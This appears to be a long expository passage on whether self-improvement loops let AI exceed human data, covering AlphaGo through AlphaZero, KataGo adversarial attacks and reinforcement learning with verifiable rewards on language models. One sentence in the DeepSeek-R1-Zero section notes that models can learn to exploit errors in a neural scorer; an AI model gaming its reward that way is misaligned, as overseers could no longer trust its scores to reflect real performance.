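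Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute that the original model had failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. They repeated the orbital experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read its activity with a linear probe. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's estimates of force correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a probe given only the raw positions. After full fine-tuning like that of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. They argue that the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge the test was meant to measure. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of a single mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance while adapting to them.

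Fine-tuning can mislead in the other direction, by overstating what a network had already learned. On a supernova simulation, the network predicted badly and the probe detected no trace of the physics, but full fine-tuning produced respectable scores because the network learned the new task during the test.

The objection weakens the claim that the orbital model had learned nothing of force, but it doesn't establish that the model had found Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered contains a 1/r² term and an extra term that isn't in the law. A probe also needs labelled examples of force, so somebody must already have the concept. And as Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue more broadly in *From Observation to Insight* that discovery consists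 of organising knowledge around reusable mechanisms, and that accurate prediction alone is not enough.

### What a model knows and what it writes

Suppose that training on texts up to 1601 produced a network that had worked out that Mars's orbit is an ellipse. If someone asked it in plain words what path Mars follows, it would probably still answer with circles, as an educated person of the time would have. Knowing about the ellipse lowers the loss on Brahe's journal but not on a treatise by somebody who believed in circles. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone person. She may guess every mistake correctly and still be far less error-prone than her character, although the audience sees only the mistakes.

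Actual language models show a related gap between knowing a law and applying it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them. They asked the models to predict the remaining forces, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though Newton's law is in many textbooks. The test covered five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old, so we can't infer from it how current models would do.

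Sometimes a better prompt is enough to bring out hidden ability. A researcher can describe an experiment and ask for the result, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to several possible results, because the most likely text in such passages tends to be true. Lowering the temperature removes occasional mistakes but not those that follow from an author's settled beliefs. A prompt written as a physics paper from 2100 helps less than one might hope, since people made up every such paper in the training data. Probes don't depend on what the model would write, but they work only for quantities that people already know how to name and measure.

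The more general remedy is further training that rewards correct answers instead of likely ones, so that the model no longer gains by repeating an author's mistake. This is a self-improvement loop, but a little of it might be enough if pretraining has already built the ability, much as a small model's labels drew out what GPT-4 could already do. A network that had learned only ellipses would have to learn the rest from the reward.

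## Self-play in board games: from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Board games are the clearest case of AI systems passing the best people. DeepMind's programs for Go did it first with the help of human games and then without any. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Experts thought that a computer was at least ten years from beating an elite professional when Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced a program that had already beaten the European champion. (Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and leads it.)

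### AlphaGo began as an imitator

AlphaGo's training started much like a language model's. Its policy network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. It learned to predict the human move 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. The lecture notes *AlphaGo* state the ceiling argument as fact, saying that such a network "can only be as good as the humans it imitates".

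The second stage was self-play, in which the network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program changed the network's weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α · z · Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the move that the network played in position sₜ, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. The symbol ∇ log p stands for the change in the weights that would make the move more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Every move in a won game becomes slightly more likely, including the bad ones. This is crude, but good moves turn up in wins more often than bad moves do, so the mistakes average out over many games.

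This stage took one day and about 1.3 million games, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The resulting network did not look ahead, yet it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that searches many possible continuations. An earlier network trained only by imitation won 11% of its games against Pachi. AlphaGo's network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it started as, which is a more direct measure of what self-play added.

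In the third stage, DeepMind trained a value network on 30 million positions from self-play games to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by trying thousands of continuations. The policy network picked the moves worth trying. AlphaGo evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and some quick games played to the end, then played the move that the search had tried most often.

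AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. According to Google DeepMind, it then beat Lee Sedol, widely considered the best player of the decade, 4–1 in March 2016.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui still relied partly on imitating people, because its search used the policy network trained on human games rather than the stronger one from self-play. Plaat reports DeepMind's guess at the reason for this choice, that human games suggest a wider range of good moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single favourite.

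DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* also measured how much each part contributed. It used the Elo scale, on which a player who is D points ahead expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

or about 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for a lead of 400. The imitation network alone rated about 1,500. Adding search and quick playouts, whose moves also came from human games, raised this to about 2,400, and adding the value network brought it to about 2,900, roughly Fan Hui's own rating. More than half of the gain therefore came from search on top of imitation, with no self-improvement loop. But it took the value network, which learned from self-play, to reach professional strength.

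### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with random weights and the rules of Go. It had no human games to learn from. A single network with weights θ replaced the two earlier ones, taking a position s and giving

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a forecast of the result between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

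To choose a move in a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each simulation started from the current position and moved forward through the tree of possible continuations, always taking the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + η · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried move a in position s, and the sum under the root adds up the tries for all moves b. Q(s, a) is the average forecast v over the positions those tries led to, P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move, and η is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the program used the forecast to update Q and N for every move on the way there.

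Suppose the search has run 100 simulations, and η is 1. Move A has a network probability of 60%, 80 tries and an average forecast of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.60 × 10/81, or 0.17. Move B has a probability of only 5%, but its four tries have averaged 0.30, so it scores 0.30 + 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.40. The next simulation therefore tries B. A search can thus arrive at a move to which the network had given a low probability. When AlphaGo played its 37th move against Lee Sedol, it estimated that a person would choose that move about once in 10,000 times.

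After the last simulation, the program turned the counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

where τ is a temperature that works as it does in language models. It then drew its move from π. At the end of the game the rules determined the winner, which set z to +1 or −1 for each position, depending on whether the player about to move went on to win. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss

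l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network forecast 0.6 for a player who then lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, whereas a forecast of −0.6 would have made it 0.16. The last term, a small constant c times the sum of the squared weights, discourages overfitting.

The middle term is the same cross-entropy used in pretraining, except that the target comes from the search instead of a human author. If B in the example ended up with 90% of the tries, training would raise the network's probability for B from 5% towards 90%. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by imitation, but it imitated itself with 1,600 simulations of lookahead. This is an example of distillation, in which a model learns to produce directly what a slower process produced. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target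 to imitate.

The loop also yields more training information per game than AlphaGo's earlier self-play did. That method used a game's single result to train every move, while the search gives each position its own target. The result z is still essential because the search relies on the network's forecasts, and only real results correct those forecasts when they are wrong.

### Was human data a handicap?

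AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, with roughly 0.4 seconds of search per move, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). At 25,000 games per round of the loop, this is fewer than 200 rounds. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After 40 days of training, it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, a later version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

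Many people concluded that human data had held the earlier programs back. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". The lecture notes suggest that human knowledge may even do harm in Go by narrowing the search and introducing human biases.

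The 100–0 score can't isolate the effect of human games, because the two programs differed in much more than their use of those games. Plaat notes that merging the two networks into one added about 600 Elo points, and a newer network design added about 600 more. A 600-point lead alone is enough to win 97% of games.

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used AlphaGo Zero's learning method and network design, although it started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. On DeepMind's chart, the version that beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the decade, has an Elo rating of about 3,700, Master about 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero just over 5,000. Master therefore surpassed the earlier version by more than 1,000 points despite starting from human games. That start may explain part of the remaining gap to AlphaGo Zero, but the handcrafted features could too.

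DeepMind also compared self-play with imitation by training a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. This network remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training and was also better at forecasting who would win professional games. At least in Go, then, predicting expert moves more accurately doesn't guarantee stronger play. The comparison is not quite even, since the self-play network learned from about thirty times as many games, but a shortage of games is one of the problems with human data that self-play removes.

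Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from search during the match. Without search, the finished network was rated about 3,050, close to the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and about 2,000 points below the full program. Forty days of distillation had brought the network to a professional level, but the program still had to search before every move to play far beyond the human level.

### One method for three games

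Go suits this kind of learning unusually well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and every game ends in a win or a loss. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested whether the method would work elsewhere by applying a slightly simplified version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They trained a separate network for each game with almost identical settings, then had each network play 100 games against a leading program.

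| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion | Result of the 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | 60 wins, 40 losses against three-day AlphaGo Zero |

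Computers had surpassed people at chess by the late 1990s, long before AlphaZero. Stockfish evaluated positions using rules that people had written and tuned over many years, whereas AlphaZero learned to evaluate them from its own games. AlphaZero also examined far fewer positions, about 80,000 per second compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Some chess programmers objected that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish, for example by fixing its time at one minute per move. DeepMind answered in the 2018 *Science* version of the paper, which reports a 1,000-game match under more usual time limits. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

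During training, AlphaZero also rediscovered and regularly played each of the 12 chess openings most common among people. Because it had no access to human games, those openings probably reflect something about chess as well as human habit. This is some evidence against the idea that human data mainly teaches a system human prejudices.

AlphaZero's short training times later came up in arguments about how fast AI in general might pass human level. But Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games, which included 44 million games of chess. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

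### The conditions for self-play

AlphaZero's self-play loop relied on exact rules, the ability to simulate games at will, a clear result for each game, and an opponent that improved along with the learner. Programs for other games have since shown that some of these conditions matter more than others.

AlphaZero used the rules to work out what position each move in its search would lead to. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to predict the consequences of moves and searched within those predictions. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. A search can therefore work without being given the rules. But MuZero still needed a simulator to practise in, which applied the rules, listed the legal moves and provided the result in the millions of real games it learned from.

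The amount of practice needed grows quickly as games become more complicated. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, by self-play from random weights and without any tree search. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, with the game restricted to 17 of its more than 100 characters. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. The result shows that a self-play loop can surpass the best human players without using search to improve, but only if enough practice can be simulated to make up for a much cruder training signal. No one could collect 45,000 years of experience in surgery, and the lecture notes use a surgical robot as their example of when starting from human demonstrations can be essential.

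A game of Dota lasts most of an hour and contains thousands of decisions, so the final result provides little information about any one of them. OpenAI's researchers therefore gave the program small rewards during the game for things that usually help a team win, such as collecting gold, and they had to know the game well enough to choose these rewards. In Go, the result alone was enough. A simulator determines who won in both games, but there is no equivalent way to decide which of two copies of a language model has won an argument about history.

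In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the difficulty suits the learner at every stage and winning never becomes too easy to teach it anything. But if strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the learner may cycle through the three without getting better overall. This is a serious problem in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden from them.

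AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, is the main case among these later games where imitation mattered. It first learned from 971,000 recorded human games, and imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8% of them in 2019. Throughout that second phase, DeepMind penalised it for moving too far from human play, and it became far weaker when the researchers removed the human data. A program that starts with random play rarely finds good plans in StarCraft, because there are so many possible actions at each moment and good plans take so long to show results.

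To prevent the circling, DeepMind trained a league of opponents, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the main program. AlphaStar needed both human games and these specially designed opponents, and it still finished at the level of the top players, not clearly above them. Of the cases here, it offers the strongest support for starting with human data. There is no sign that the data limited its later progress, since the program improved well beyond the level it had reached by imitation.

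### Stratego for a few thousand dollars

Stratego, a board wargame with 40 pieces per side, tests whether self-play works when players can't see the whole position. Neither player knows what an enemy piece is until it attacks or is attacked. Ordinary tree search fails because the program doesn't know what position it is searching from, and a good move often depends on what the opponent will infer from it. A player who attacks only with strong pieces soon reveals which ones they are, so players also have to bluff.

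In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report that they trained a "vastly superhuman" Stratego program for only a few thousand dollars. They say earlier developers had spent millions without reaching the level of the top human players. Their program combines self-play with a form of search that they developed for games with hidden information.

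Hidden information had seemed a possible limit on self-play and search, but it did not prove to be one in Stratego. The fall in cost is just as important. Better algorithms succeeded where an earlier effort had spent millions and failed, so an expensive failure does not necessarily mean that a problem is beyond the method. Stratego still meets the other conditions, since its rules are exact, a computer can play it any number of times, and it is always clear who won.

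### How people beat superhuman Go programs

None of these results shows that a program plays well in every position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had also learned by self-play. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays at a superhuman level.

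The attackers did not play Go well, and human amateurs could easily beat an early version. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known attack, KataGo forms a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to respond to the danger until the whole ring is lost. Even a mediocre human player would often notice the danger in time.

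Wang and colleagues found that the same attack also worked on superhuman Go programs other than KataGo without further training. People can use it too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without help from a computer during play.

Self-play is a likely explanation. A program that plays only against copies of itself sees the positions that those copies steer towards. Strong players have little reason to build these rings, so KataGo rarely had to judge one. Its opponents improved alongside it and shared its blind spots, so they were no better at exploiting the mistake than it was at avoiding it. The attackers didn't share those blind spots because they trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and were rewarded only for beating it.

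This limits what "superhuman" means for these programs. KataGo is far stronger than any person in the positions that normally arise, but not in every legal position, and it misjudges some that people judge correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though. We don't know how many similar blind spots people have, because nobody can search for them by playing millions of games against a human champion who never adapts.

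Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers, led by Tom Tseng, tested three defences, training a new attacker against each improved program. One defence added positions with such rings to KataGo's training, and the new attacker won 91% of its games. Another alternated between training attackers and training the defender over many rounds, and the last attacker won 81%.

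The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The attacker still won 78% of games, so the old network design was probably not the main cause of the weakness. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice, and the defenders knew what kind of mistake to train against, but they still could not eliminate it.

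## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks: new abilities or better use of old ones

The Go programs learned from the results of games, which were determined by the rules. Some of a language model's tasks can also be checked automatically. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or check a formal proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on such tasks, and laboratories use it to make reasoning models, which write out pages of working before they answer.

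RLVR clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, pretraining sets a limit that this kind of loop can't pass. That limit could be above or below human level.

### One step of training

Much of the published work uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). A training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem. The model samples a group of G different answers. An automatic check gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

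Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

Finally, the program changes the model's weights to increase

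(1/G) · Σᵢ min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

where ρᵢ is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε at 0.2, for example, a right answer that has already become 20% more likely earns nothing for a further rise. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

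### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers told the base model to write its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. They did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models can learn to exploit errors in that scoring.

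The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work, tried other approaches and wrote "wait" when it went back over a step. DeepSeek gave it no examples of these habits during this training.

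But R1-Zero's base model already solved almost one AIME problem in six, and it had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, which probably included people correcting themselves. The average competitor is also a much lower standard than the best one. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was limited at general writing, so DeepSeek did begin training the later R1 model with thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

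### Without a success there is nothing to reinforce

If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a problem with probability 0.1, a group of 16 answers has about an 81% chance of including at least one correct answer. At a probability of 0.001, the chance is only 1.6%. DeepSeek went through R1-Zero's questions about 1.6 times, so a question that the model solved once in a thousand attempts had roughly a 2.5% chance of ever producing a correct answer to learn from.

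Practice on easier problems can change this. If it raises the model's chance of solving a hard problem from 0.001 to 0.1, the hard problem becomes useful for training. The exploration limit therefore depends on the gaps in difficulty between problems. A model can improve a lot if each problem prepares it for the next, but it gets stuck where the difficulty jumps too much.

### How much one answer teaches

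Even a success provides little information. A Dwarkesh Podcast discussion measures the information in a pass-or-fail result as

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail grade gives a model 1 bit of information when it succeeds half the time and 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand tries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of the training run. A human text of 10,000 tokens could thus provide some 30,000 bits, while the grade on the model's own answer of the same length provides at most one. Models also write more slowly than they read, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that generating long answers takes much more compute than processing existing text.

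An experiment with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, suggests the same. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in reinforcement learning, even very small sets of added weights worked as well as training the whole model, as predicted from the low information content of the training signal.

R1-Zero's 5.3 million results carry at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. That seems little for learning new mathematics, but plenty for choosing among methods the model already knows. The same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out AlphaGo Zero, which had only 4.9 million game results to learn from but got most of its information from its search.

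The introduction to *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts AlphaGo's search with reinforcement learning on language models. The search suggests a better action at each move, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning must work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also rewards the false starts in a correct solution, just as AlphaGo's early self-play rewarded the bad moves in a won game.

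Search is difficult to transfer from Go to language because language offers far more continuations, nearly all of them nonsense. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that pretraining makes exploration possible by making sensible continuations more likely, but also keeps it close to what the base model would have written.

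### AlphaProof: search with a proof checker

Formal mathematics makes search practical again. In the language Lean, people write proofs as a series of short commands. The computer checks each command and reports what remains to be proved, so a program can search through commands much as AlphaZero searches through moves. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof does this. Silver and Sutton cite the hundred million proofs that AlphaProof generated.

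Reinforcement learning needed many more statements to prove than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate ordinary problems into Lean. This produced 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). The statements didn't need accompanying proofs, because Lean can check any proof the system finds.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also learned during the test. It generated many variants of the problem and trained on them, as Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* describes. Some variants are easier than the original, so they can serve as intermediate steps when the system would otherwise have no successes to learn from.

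AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2024). AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest in the competition, according to the DAIR.AI page on *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. It needed several days of computation, while the students had nine hours (Science Media Centre Spain, *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025). AlphaProof shows that a loop can overcome a shortage of successful attempts if it has a reliable checker, a workable search and a way to make easier problems, but most RLVR on language models has only the checker.

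### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR lets models solve problems that their base models can't. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on six problem sets, using the same prompts and sampling settings and up to 1,024 answers per problem. They ran similar tests on programming and problems with images.

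The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with more attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed it over time. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent:

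| Stage of training | Training problems | New problems from the same source | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the training problems, single-attempt accuracy more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. But on MATH500, a set of competition problems, pass@256 rose slightly before it fell, and one of the five other algorithms tested slightly raised pass@256 on all three problem sets.

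In two comparisons, RL-trained models solved only one problem that their starting models had not. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of them.

With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses, especially on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

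A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. In this case distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded what the model could do, but it required a stronger model to imitate.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.001, its pass@1000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 samples is correct, is 63%. By this measure, the problem is probably within the model's reach. But the ability is useless to someone who can't tell which, if any, of the thousand answers is right. Training that raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.9 would help that person enormously, but it would raise pass@1000 only from 63% to about 100%.

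Failing on every sample also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If each sample has a 0.001 probability of success, all 256 samples will fail 77% of the time. With unlimited samples, a language model would eventually produce any proof, as random typing would, because it gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of samples. A "reasoning boundary" measured this way always depends on how many samples the model is allowed.

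Averages can also hide gains. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%. The drop would be the same whether or not the model had learned anything new about the first problem.

### New abilities from more reliable steps

Gains in reliability compound over the steps of a solution. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes all five 17% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities through this compounding.

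They tested the idea on four algebraic systems designed so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. Using GRPO, they trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then gave them problems with two to five operations. After training, the models could solve problems they had previously failed in extensive sampling. Success on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, including some single steps, because the training rewards average performance rather than performance on each skill.

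Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues drew 128 samples and treated a problem with no successes as one the model couldn't solve. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would solve the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues' tests allowed up to 1,024 attempts, and at that number the model would count as already having the ability.

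The argument is stronger for longer problems. If a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of solving the whole problem is about one in 29 billion, too low for any realistic amount of sampling to find a solution. Training only on individual steps could raise the success rate to 95% per step, and the model would then solve the whole problem 36% of the time. The model must already be capable of each step before training, and someone or something has to break the problem into those steps.

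In related work from 2025, Yuan and colleagues taught a model some simple text operations separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one to the output of another. The model could then handle longer combinations than it had practised. Reinforcement learning did more than make known steps more reliable, because the model also learned how to combine them.

### Gains hidden by losses

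*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes what Yue and colleagues infer from a falling average. When a model gives eight answers per problem, a single correct one suggests a success rate of around one in eight. At that rate, 256 attempts are virtually certain to include a success, so more training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model favour a few methods and lose others.

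In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the 5th and 20th pass, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved. A few apparent gains could be luck, since a second set of 256 attempts sometimes succeeds where the first failed.

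In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong. GRPO provides no training signal in such cases because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 regardless of the others, which raised pass@256 above the base model on difficult tests. The training made those answers less likely and so shifted probability towards ones the model hadn't tried. This can find a solution by elimination, but it doesn't indicate which alternative is better.

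The final method mostly preserved what the base model could do. Pass@256 stayed level on one test and rose by less than half a point on two others. On the 2025 AIME it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, only three more problems out of 30. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that RLVR can avoid narrowing a model's range than that it can greatly widen it.

### Help from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each problem to measure how hard it was for a particular model. A teacher then supplied worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, and the model trained on these before ordinary GRPO. The researchers repeated this for three rounds.

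Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The result suggests that a few well-placed examples can help models solve problems that they could not solve with reinforcement learning alone.

But the teacher brought in knowledge from outside the loop. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model expands the range of problems a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues show that very little data can be enough. People could also serve as the teacher, but only for problems they can solve themselves. For a problem that nobody has solved, no human expert or stronger model is available to write the example.

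### A few decisions per answer

If RLVR only concentrated a model on its most probable answers, the same benefit might be possible without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power. It works like a low temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Power sampling raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the RL-trained version. It brought no consistent gain on AIME problems.

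They then let the base model write most of each answer, but used the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did in these combined answers, recovered 35% of the gain. Rules that inserted words such as "wait" did not reproduce the rest.

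The base model clearly had most of what it needed to write the solutions. But the few borrowed choices had large effects because the rest of each answer built on them, and the answers became almost twice as long. Sharpening the base model's own preferences did not produce these choices. Reinforcement learning supplied information about which approach to take, even if it taught few new techniques.

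The combination also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't require the loss of range seen under ordinary RLVR, although avoiding that loss by running both models at every token would take a lot of compute.

### Evidence from inside the models

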